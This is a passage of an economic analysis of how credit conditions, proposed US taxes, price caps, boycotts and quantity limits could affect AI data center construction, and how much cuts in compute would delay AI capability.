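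Bond investors were calmer in 2026. Brill reports that investment-grade companies in general paid less than 0.8 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. But investors in AI projects have become choosier, and want faster repayment, stronger leases, and finished buildings rather than ones under construction. Brill's firm is holding back cash in the hope of better terms, so he has some interest in predicting that borrowers will have to offer them.

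The market distinguishes sharply between borrowers. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company fails to repay its debt. Moltzen gives the cost of protecting $10 million of debt for five years at the end of November, which can be turned into a rough chance of default:

| Company | Payment up front | Payment each year | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
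| CoreWeave | $2.3 million | $500,000 | About 2 in 3 |
| Oracle | $1 million | $100,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| Nvidia | $156,000 | $100,000 | About 1 in 9 |

The odds of default in the last column are based on lenders recovering 40% after a default and a discount rate of 5% a year. They probably overstate the real odds, because sellers of protection also charge extra for taking the risk. The differences between companies are more informative. In July 2024 a buyer of protection on Oracle received about $260,000 up front instead of paying $1 million.

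There are few clear signs that a lack of money has cut construction. Late deliveries caused Microsoft's cut in October. The best example of money as the limit is the four months when computing providers refused to sign with OpenAI, which ended as soon as OpenAI raised more money. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) says that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit, but offers no evidence for this. The paper, from Microsoft, describes software that sorts requests by length so that short ones don't wait behind long ones. On one hour of real traffic, the software roughly halved the number of chips needed. If credit did tighten, companies could get more out of the chips they have.

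### What if lenders stopped?

A rough calculation suggests that a complete stop in lending would end most of the growth in the hyperscalers' spending but would not end construction. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and have free cash flow of minus $200 billion, their businesses must generate about $800 billion. They could still spend that $800 billion without new borrowing if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. That is 20% below plan but about 10% more than they expect to spend in 2026.

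The two forecasts come from different people and may cover slightly different companies, so the result is approximate. It is also optimistic, since lenders would probably stop because of disappointing AI revenue, which could reduce cash from operations too. If lenders stopped and cash from operations were a quarter lower, the hyperscalers could spend $600 billion, about 18% less than in 2026.

Repaying old debt would add little pressure. By Moltzen's count, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must together repay $9.5 billion of bonds in the first half of 2027, about 1% of the expected capex for that year.

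Companies that rent out computing power would suffer much more. CoreWeave and the developers at Anthropic's five sites build mainly with borrowed money. Hyperscalers also rent from such companies, so part of their expansion depends on weaker borrowers.

The dependence on lenders will grow if the forecasts are right. The buildout could need investment of 3.6% of US GDP a year through 2032, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*. That is about two and a half times the share that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements, finds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements are paying for a rising share of AI capital spending.

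### The telecom collapse

The last comparable boom ended badly for lenders. In the late 1990s companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but many in the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months, and the companies built for the faster rate. Although demand was growing fast, revenue fell short and lenders withdrew. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, and US telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half within about three years.

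Suppliers' credit also made that boom larger. The equipment maker Lucent lent customers money to buy its products. When one of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loan and the customer. Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders has a similar weakness, although Broadcom keeps a claim on equipment that many other companies currently want.

According to 樊志菁's summary of the Fed's comparison, AI investment may soon be growing faster than telecom investment did. An important difference, the Fed notes, is that hyperscalers' strong cash flow has reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. WorldCom had no separate business, such as search or online retail, to fund its cables.

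AI chips differ from fiber in two other ways that matter for construction. Nearly every AI chip is busy, while much of the fiber lay unused for years. Chips also don't last as long as fiber, which companies could buy cheaply after the crash and use for decades. Charles Fisher of Lambda, who used to raise money for cable companies, told The Information that lenders hesitate over AI partly because they expect chips to lose their value in six years. A glut of chips would therefore clear sooner than the glut of fiber did, but lenders would recover less. The buildings and power connections would keep their value longer than the chips, and a recovery could make use of them.

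### Grades

In late 2026, capital is already the binding limit for some weaker companies, but not for the largest ones. These grades apply to lasting changes in expected profit.

| Source of money | If expected profit rises | If expected profit falls |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | Responds within about a year, up to what their businesses earn | Falls slowly, because search, advertising and shopping still bring in money |
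| Investment-grade bonds | Respond within weeks | Rates rise first, and the strongest companies can still borrow |
| Loans that suppliers back | Respond within months, until lenders doubt the suppliers' own credit | New deals stop, while lenders keep paying out on signed ones |
| Loans to weaker builders | Respond within months, usually after a strong customer signs a contract | New lending can stop within weeks |

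## Could taxes, price limits or lower demand reduce construction?

Governments and customers can lower the expected profit on AI computing even before investors lose confidence. A tax or price cap reduces the profit that companies keep (a margin-based lever), while a boycott or a limit on government purchases reduces the amount of computing that customers buy (a demand-side lever). How much construction either kind would prevent depends on who ends up paying, which changes over time.

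### Who pays a tax when supply can't grow

Suppose companies can supply only 100 units of AI computing this year because they have already used every available grid connection and chip-packaging line. Each unit costs $25 to supply, including an ordinary return on investment. Buyers want more than 100 units at that price and bid it up to $45, so sellers earn a scarcity rent of $20 on each.

Now a government taxes each unit by $10. Sellers would like to charge $55, but buyers would then want fewer than 100 units and some computing would go unsold. The price therefore stays at $45. Sellers keep $35, which is still $10 more than their cost, so they supply all 100 units, and the government collects $1,000 that used to be rent. A tax above $20 is different, because sellers would lose money at a price of $45. If buyers want two fewer units for every extra dollar, the results look like this:

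| Tax per unit | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Units supplied | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $45 | $45 | 100 | $0 |
| $10 | $45 | $35 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $20 | $45 | $25 | 100 | $2,000 |
| $25 | $50 | $25 | 90 | $2,250 |
| $35 | $60 | $25 | 70 | $2,450 |

The result is the same if buyers owe the tax instead. A buyer willing to pay $45 in total, including $10 in tax, will offer the seller $35.

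The lower output in the last two rows would take time to appear, because owners would keep running the chips they already had. Output would fall only as they stopped replacing old ones.

Several companies share the scarcity rent, and the one that is taxed may receive little of it. By Dylan Patel's figures, a cloud company earns up to $1 of scarcity rent for each hour it rents out an H100. But the cost of owning the chip includes Nvidia's profit. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75% in its 2025 financial year. If a tax made cloud companies unwilling to buy chips at today's prices, Nvidia could cut its prices substantially and still make money. The industry is therefore harder to discourage than one would expect from the cloud companies' margins alone.

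### Why the effect arrives years later

The $10 tax does not reduce this year's output, but suppliers decide whether to build new factories based on what they expect to keep, which has fallen 22%, from $45 to $35. If they respond like the turbine makers, with an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.25 after one year and 0.5 to 1 after four, output would be 2–6% lower after one year and 11–22% lower after four than without the tax.

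Those figures are probably too high. With fewer new factories, computing would be scarcer and more expensive than without the tax. Suppliers would recover part of their losses through the higher price, so buyers would share a tax that suppliers had paid alone in the first year.

A tax stops the factories that manufacturers already considered barely worth building. The imaginary $1 billion factory was just worth building if the boom lasted six years. If a tax cuts its earnings during the boom by 10%, its total earnings are worth about $950 million today, and the manufacturer doesn't build it. A manufacturer that expects the boom to last seven years would still build, because its earnings after the tax would be worth about $1,080 million.

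A tax on data centers might never affect some of the most important suppliers. TSMC expands according to the orders it expects, so the tax could take considerable profit from its customers before TSMC had any reason to build less. Landowners with grid connections would also lose rent, but they have no factory construction to cancel.

The effect of a tax also depends on how long suppliers expect it to last. They would probably ignore a tax that they expected Congress to repeal within two years. But a permanent tax due to start in 2029 could stop a factory planned in 2026.

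### Why a profits tax differs from a revenue tax

In theory, a government can tax profits heavily without changing any decision to invest, as long as it lets companies deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately instead of a little each year.

Suppose an investor spends $100 on chips that will earn $130 in today's money, and the tax rate is 30%. The immediate deduction saves the investor $30 of tax on other income, so the chips cost $70 after tax. The tax later takes 30% of the $130, leaving $91. Earning $91 on $70 is a 30% gain, the same as earning $130 on $100, because the government in effect pays 30% of the cost and takes 30% of the earnings.

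With *t* as the tax rate, *R* as the earnings in today's money and *C* as the cost, the investor's gain is:

- under a profits tax with immediate write-off, (1 − t) × (R − C)
- under a revenue tax, (1 − t) × R − C

The revenue tax can turn a gain into a loss, but the profits tax only shrinks the gain. For chips that cost $100 and bring in $102 of revenue, a 30% profits tax leaves a gain of $1.40, while a 3% revenue tax leaves a loss of $1.06.

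US law already comes close to the neutral version for chips, because companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. This rule, called bonus depreciation or full expensing, became permanent in 2025. Ending it would only delay the deductions. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $100 immediately saves $21. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves about $18.75 in today's money, discounted at 6%, so companies would lose about $2.25 for every $100 of equipment.

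AI companies often don't meet the conditions that make a profits tax harmless. The first is having other profits to deduct costs from. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't pay federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper. A young company might wait five years to use a $30 deduction, and the delay would reduce the deduction's value to about $22.

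Windfall taxes, which apply only to unusually high profits, can also discourage risky investments. Suppose a $100 investment has a one-in-four chance of returning $500 and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns $125, so it is worth making. If the government takes 30% of the $400 profit when the investment succeeds and gives nothing back when it fails, the average return falls to $95 and a sensible investor refuses. This weakness matters for frontier labs because much of the investment in them is a bet on a small chance of a very large return.

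Investors may also expect the tax rate to rise. If they deduct their costs at 20% and later pay 40% on their earnings, an investment that costs $100 and earns $120 before tax costs them $80 and returns $72 after tax. A surprise tax during one boom might therefore reduce construction only slightly in that boom but more in the next, when investors would expect another tax.

Finally, the theory assumes that anyone with a good project can borrow the money for it. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received about $68 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025. That is about 9% of their planned capital spending for 2026 and slightly more than their combined free cash flow over the past year. If they lost all of those tax breaks, they could borrow to replace the money, but a builder that lenders already distrust might have to cancel a project.

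### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI and cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. The main federal bills and drafts of 2026 would tax quite different things.

In August, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a plan to tax data centers, followed by draft legislation on October 23. Operators of US data centers would pay a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts, meaning revenue before any costs (Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, 2026). The plan would also end bonus depreciation for new data centers, and the October draft would remove research tax credits too (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The staff say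 that the tax would not end data center development and that the revenue should help workers and communities, and they do not present it as a way to slow AI.

Companies that use their own data centers have no revenue from them to tax, so for the largest operators the government would estimate minimum receipts from the site's costs plus a profit markup. If a 1 GW site's servers, buildings and electricity cost about $8.3 billion a year, a 20% markup would put its minimum receipts at about $10 billion, and a 3% tax would take $300 million. If the owner rented out the same site at the Carnegie model's starting price, it would earn about $24 billion a year and owe $720 million. A company training its own models could therefore pay less than half as much tax as one serving customers.

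Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in July, is narrower. It would end bonus depreciation for data centers that do at least 20% of their work in AI, unless they earn a high environmental rating.

Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Leddy also describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. It is based on a proposal whose designers explain it in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

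Other proposals are less developed. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) describes growing interest among economists in a compute tax, a tax on the processing power used to train and run AI. The economist Pascual Restrepo objects that it would also slow uses such as drug discovery and fraud detection. Bond Case Briefs' *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), which reprints a summary by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends distinguishing between final AI services and computing that businesses use to produce something else.

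A more basic problem with token taxes is defining a token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how a government would identify one. Tokens also vary widely in price. A tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a small model priced at 50 cents per million, but add only 4% to the price of a large one priced at $25. The tax could push customers toward the models that use the most computing.

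### State exemptions and tariffs

Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* opposes federal, state and local tax breaks, arguing that they drain money from schools. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* counters that states usually exempt machinery that businesses use in production, and that servers are production equipment.

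In 2026, Virginia debated how to tax its more than 600 data centers. The Senate wanted a new charge on the industry that would raise $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, while the House wanted to keep the industry's tax exemption and study the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger sided with the House because she thought ending the exemption would break a promise to the industry. The budget that lawmakers sent her in June kept the exemption and added the country's first tax on data centers' electricity, according to Koklanaris's *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) suggests that other states could copy this model of encouraging investment and then taxing operation.

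A builder has good reason to prefer an electricity tax to a sales tax on equipment. The electricity tax costs nothing until the site is running, while the sales tax is due when the equipment arrives. At 6%, the sales tax on $2.6 billion of servers for a 100 MW site would be $156 million, and the owner would owe sales tax again each time it replaced the chips.

President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026 but exempted chips for US data centers. The government could still remove the exemption and extend the tariff to servers. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, which CCIA paid for, estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout. That figure seems to treat every chip as imported. CSIS elsewhere assumes that imports are 60% of the total, which would make the increase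 about $860 billion. CSIS doesn't expect a tariff this high, and says an exemption for companies with US operations would leave little extra cost.

### How large the taxes are

The Carnegie model estimates the cost of several tax changes for a 100 MW US site with a life cycle value of about $10 billion. It doesn't include a revenue tax or an electricity tax, but its other results allow rough estimates of their effects. Since 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%, a 3% revenue tax should lower it by about 5.1%. An electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add 13% to the model's price of 7.5 cents, so it should cost the site a little over half as much as a 25% price increase.

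| Change | Loss in life cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, for comparison | $543 million |
| 3% tax on revenue | About $510 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Losing bonus depreciation | $61 million |
| One cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity | About $59 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues define moderate tariffs as 20% on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of the increase. Sellers would absorb the rest, which is plausible if they earn large rents.

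All five taxes together would cost about $1.1 billion, or 11% of the site's value. The builder would still expect to gain almost $9 billion, so these taxes wouldn't give it a reason to stop. But the model starts from a high rental price, and the site could earn much less. If the site's value falls as fast when revenue drops as it rises when revenue grows, revenue would have to be about 59% below the forecast to make the site worthless, or about 54% below with all five taxes. The builder's uncertainty about future revenue is much larger than that difference.

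### Would these taxes end new construction?

Some critics think a revenue tax would do far more damage. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that such a tax "could end new data center development." He uses Tax Foundation estimates for a hypothetical $1 billion data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% revenue tax would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of profit, the total would reach 100%. With a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places he considers.

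The arithmetic is right for a business like that, except that it slightly overstates the tax's effect because companies can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable profit. But few builders of AI data centers in 2026 resemble that business. The imaginary site's annual revenue is 22% of its construction cost, while the Carnegie site's is over 60% in its first year at full capacity. At Dylan Patel's highest rental price, the owner of an H100 keeps about 42% of revenue as profit, so a 3% tax would take only 7% of that profit. A company planning to build could also choose a site outside Santa Clara County.

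The Tax Foundation's Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make a similar point about margins in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. A 4% revenue tax takes 40% of profit from a company with a 10% margin, and 200% from one with a 2% margin. However, they estimate that Warner's bill would make the US economy only slightly smaller in the long run, by less than 0.05%. The bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but yearly revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to slightly below zero from 2034 because companies would take the same deductions later. They report no separate estimate of the bill's effect on data center construction.

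CCIA estimates a larger effect for tariffs. It multiplies the 78% of data center spending that goes to computing equipment by an 80% import share and a 25% tariff, which makes the buildout 15.6% more expensive. It then assumes that hyperscalers would cancel, delay or move abroad 10% of their planned spending, developers that depend on debt 40%, and everyone else 20%. Weighted by each group's share, the total is:

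(60% × 10%) + (30% × 40%) + (10% × 20%) = 20%

The elasticity of about 1.3 comes from those assumptions, not from observed behavior. CCIA also doesn't consider what would happen to the grid connections and chips that cancelled projects gave up. If a debt-financed developer withdrew from a connected site in 2026, a hyperscaler short of power would probably take it over. US construction would then fall by less than 20%, and the largest companies would own more of it.

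In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax. They add that a tax on true windfall profits would not discourage investment, but that such profits are hard to identify and the tax might raise little money for years.

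The worked example supports Gordon and Patel while supply is fixed. The government collects the first $2,000 without reducing output. Raising the tax from $20 to $35 brings in only another $450 and reduces output by 30 units. But between those two rates, a higher tax still raises more money while slowing the industry, so the choice between revenue and slower growth is less strict than Gordon and Patel suggest. In a growing industry, a tax can also do both over time. The $10 tax could raise more each year while capacity fell further behind what it would have been without the tax.

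Cato's warning becomes more plausible as the shortage ends. If new factories caught up with demand, competition would push rental prices toward cost, leaving no scarcity profits to absorb even a small revenue tax. Companies that rent out computing on thin margins and borrowed money would lose those profits first. Casar's token tax could make the timing worse if its rate rises with unemployment. AI companies could probably afford a higher rate when AI causes the layoffs, but in an ordinary recession the rate would rise while their customers were cutting back.

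The Tax Policy Center's argument fits most US construction better for the next year or two. Over five years or more, a lasting tax would probably reduce construction somewhat. A small tax imposed after a glut could hurt construction more than a large one imposed in 2026.

### Moving abroad

A US tax could also change where companies build. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a compute tax would send investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide.

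The Carnegie model gives this some support. The UAE is already 3.5% more valuable than the United States as a location, and a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth of ten, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. A 3% revenue tax costs nearly as much as that delay, so it would probably have a similar effect on the ranking.

The ranking doesn't show how many sites those countries could provide. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. If new construction is split the same way, moving a tenth of US construction abroad would require builders elsewhere to do about 30% more, while facing their own queues and equipment shortages. The data center company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land. War is another obstacle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long conflict with Iran would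 leave the UAE 7.8% behind the United States, in sixth place, because of delays, shipping problems and insurance. Companies would therefore move few projects within a year or two, and more if they expected the tax to last.

A US tax would reduce the world's total data center construction only if it made suppliers expand less or took more than the whole economic rent. If chips are the limit, TSMC makes the same number whatever the US tax rate, and chips that don't go to Texas go to another country with spare power. If power is the limit everywhere, a builder that leaves a US site may find no room abroad, but another US builder will probably want the site.

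A tax's effect also depends on what is taxed. Companies can avoid chip tariffs and taxes on US data centers by building abroad. A tax on AI services sold to Americans would apply wherever the data center is, even in Canada. Wyden's staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve the US market, but they would tax data centers in space.

State taxes are easier to avoid, because a company can build in another state and keep the same customers and suppliers under the same federal law. If Virginia had repealed its exemption, some projects would probably have gone to other states, with little change in the national total. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, wants to end the subsidies and expects companies to build the data centers anyway. That expectation is hard to reconcile with his colleague's warning about a 3% tax, since by the Carnegie figures losing state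 incentives would cost companies about two-thirds as much as that tax.

### Price and margin caps

A price cap lowers sellers' profits as a tax does, but the money goes to buyers. In the worked example, a cap of $35 leaves sellers with $35 a unit, just as the $10 tax does, and they still supply all 100 units. Buyers save $1,000 in total. At the lower price, buyers want 120 units if demand continues along the same line, so sellers have to choose who gets the 100 units.

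A legal cap on the rental price of chips would probably favor large companies with long contracts, while a startup willing to pay more might get no chips. TSMC's stable prices already work somewhat like such a cap, and TSMC favors long-standing customers.

A cap would also reduce the reward for opening early, which pays for expensive turbines and fuel cells. If builders who used them had costs of $38 a unit, a $35 cap would stop them even though buyers would pay $45. The cap could cut construction sooner than the example suggests by eliminating the expensive substitutes that respond fastest.

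A margin cap, which limits profit as a percentage of cost, would still let companies use expensive power, but it would give them less reason to control costs. With a 20% limit, a seller whose unit costs $25 can charge $30, and a seller whose unit costs $38 can charge $45.60. The cap would also be hard to enforce on companies like Google, which designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, because the government would have to decide what each internal step should cost.

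### Public purchasing limits and boycotts

A government could limit its own purchases of AI, and consumers could refuse to buy it, but neither would have much effect on construction while waiting lists for computing are long. In the earlier example with 130 units of demand and 100 of supply, if public agencies accounted for 5% of demand and all stopped buying, customers would still want about 123 units.

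A boycott that permanently removed a tenth of demand would lower the ratio of demand to supply, but at the 2026 growth rates of AI revenue and computing capacity, growth would restore it in less than three months. To keep affecting construction, a boycott would have to keep gaining supporters about as fast as AI gained customers.

Boycotts can hurt one company much more than the industry. If customers left one lab for a rival, total demand would hardly change, but the first lab might struggle to pay for the data centers it had promised to rent. Its lenders could refuse new loans, and construction for that lab would slow. The rival would need more computing power and could take over some of the sites.

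The conditions a government attaches to its purchases may have more influence than the money it spends. A lab might accept a safety requirement to keep a public contract, or to reassure banks and hospitals that follow the government's standards. Such conditions could change how companies build AI, but they wouldn't reduce the number of data centers unless they limited construction.

### Direct limits on quantity

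A direct limit reduces construction even when profits are very high. If a law held output in the worked example to 80 units, buyers would bid the price up to $55, and sellers would earn $30 of rent on each unit instead of $20. Existing owners would collect $2,400, which is $400 more than before, unless the government auctioned the right to build and kept the money. Higher rents would also give companies more reason to lobby against the limit or build where it doesn't apply. Senator Wyden's proposed ban on public lands would leave private land available (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, 2026). The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March would cover private land too, and would last until national safeguards were in place (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).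 Companies could still build abroad, but only as fast as other countries could provide power and permits.

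## How much later would AI arrive if less were built?

If fewer AI data centers were built, the delay in AI reaching a given level of capability would depend on several steps between a builder's expected profit and a lab's next model.

### From expected profit to capability

Lower expected profits would delay AI only if they reduced capex, and if lower capex left the world with less installed computing power and frontier labs with less of it for research and training. Those labs would also have to progress more slowly as a result.

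The effects multiply because each step passes on only part of the change before it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same rule to model AI research, multiplying the elasticities along each path. Suppose the price that sellers expect falls by 10%, and each 1% fall reduces new capacity by 0.75% after four years. Labs outbid other users, so they lose only 0.8% of their computing power for each 1% that the world loses. They also protect research at the expense of customers, so research computing falls by only half as much as their total:

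10% × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3%

The last two numbers are made up, while 0.75 is the middle of the elasticity range for turbine makers over four years. After one year, that elasticity is only 0.1 to 0.25, so research computing would be 0.4–1% lower. If any step had no effect, AI would arrive on the same date no matter how far profits fell.

### A 10% cut and a 50% cut from 2029

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power at the end of 2028, and the total grows 2.6-fold a year, as Li estimated for 2026. Without a cut, builders add 160 units in 2029 and the total reaches 260. If they add 10% less, it reaches 244. The delay is the time that normal growth would take to get from 244 to 260:

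ln(260 ÷ 244) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 0.07 years, or about 0.8 months

If builders add 10% less computing power each year than they otherwise would have, and no chips wear out, the delay in reaching a given amount of computing power grows and then levels off. The table also shows a 50% cut.

| Cut in new capacity | Delay at the end of 2029 | Delay at the end of 2030 | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
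| 50% | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 8.7 months |

The delay is shorter at first because chips installed before 2029 keep running. They would have made up 38% of the total at the end of 2029 but only 15% a year later, so they soon do little to shorten the delay.

These delays are short because computing power is growing so fast. If it grew only 1.6-fold a year, about the rate at which individual chips improve, the eventual delays would be 2.7 months and nearly 18 months. A lasting fall in the growth rate would delay AI more than a one-time cut. If growth dropped from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year in 2029 and stayed there, the delay would grow by six months every year.

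A delay in computing power may delay capability by less, because labs also find better algorithms, which let them train an equally capable model with less computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of the cut, the eventual delays would be 0.6 months for the 10% cut and 3.8 months for the 50% cut. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as growth in computing power did, the delays would stay at 1.3 and 8.7 months.

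Even the smaller cut would require a substantial fall in expected profit. With an elasticity of 0.5 to 1 after four years, the price sellers expect would have to fall by 10–20%. If sellers bore the full burden of a 3% revenue tax, new capacity would fall by 1.5–3%, which would eventually delay computing power by 6 to 12 days.

### What could make the delay shorter

Labs can move computing power from other work to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a lab that spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers, with 7% idle. If that lab lost 10% of its computing power, it could keep all of its capabilities research by using the idle chips and taking a little from customers. If it lost half, it would have 22% less for capabilities research even if it stopped serving customers and doing safety work.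 Small cuts may therefore have almost no effect on research, while large ones would affect it considerably.

AI can also do some of the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help before progress kept accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their estimates, each extra point on the index would need to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is an increase of about 9% per point:

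4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the actual return lower than 9%. But they also think the return has been rising, and the 9% is an average over more than a year.

More recent evidence suggests a stronger effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She concludes that capabilities progress at Anthropic is probably already at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

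If algorithms improved about 12-fold a year, twice as fast as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and the cut didn't slow them, a 50% cut in new capacity would delay AI by about 2.4 months instead of 3.8. But fast progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that extra computing power can speed up research without changing whether each improvement leads to a larger one. By the same reasoning, a cut could slow a self-sustaining process without ending it. In Burtsev's model, the time needed to turn an improvement into a new AI model eventually becomes the limit, and beyond that point having fewer chips would matter less.

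### What could make the delay longer

Developing better algorithms takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

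Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to show how a shortage of computing power could hold back even an unlimited number of AI researchers. If labor and computing power matter equally and both start at 1, the formula is:

research speed = (½ × computing^−0.2 + ½ × labor^−0.2)^−5

With computing power fixed, a hundred times as much labor makes research about 6 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make it more than 32 times as fast. Halving computing power slows research by 30% at the starting level of labor and by 40% with a hundred times as much. A chip shortage may therefore slow a lab staffed by many AIs more than a lab staffed by people. The −0.2 is an illustrative value for how hard it is to replace computing power with labor. If replacing it were easier, the maximum speedup from labor would be higher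 or might not exist.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs, so labs with fewer chips would get less out of them. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until labs have more computing power. Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computing power to inflate the measurements much.

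Revenue is another reason that a cut could have a larger effect over time. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help train better models. Suppose that each 10% loss of computing power reduces what a lab can afford in the next round by another 3%, and that loss reduces the following round by 0.9%, and so on. The total loss approaches 14%:

10% ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%

This loop is probably weaker while customers want more computing than exists, because companies can charge more for what they have. Labs also pay for much of their research with investors' money, so their budgets depend on expected revenue as well as current sales.

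### Published estimates

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the largest delays. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for research also grew at a steady rate. Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, so the two steady trends imply that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

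They tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing power. In both families, the time horizon rose with computing power roughly as their model predicts, across about four orders of magnitude. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to shrink at the highest levels of computing power.

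The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computing, in which growth slows around 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is among the works cited as grounds for expecting a slowdown. With the slowdown, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If the gains from computing power shrink as it grows, even one-week tasks would be delayed seven years instead of two.

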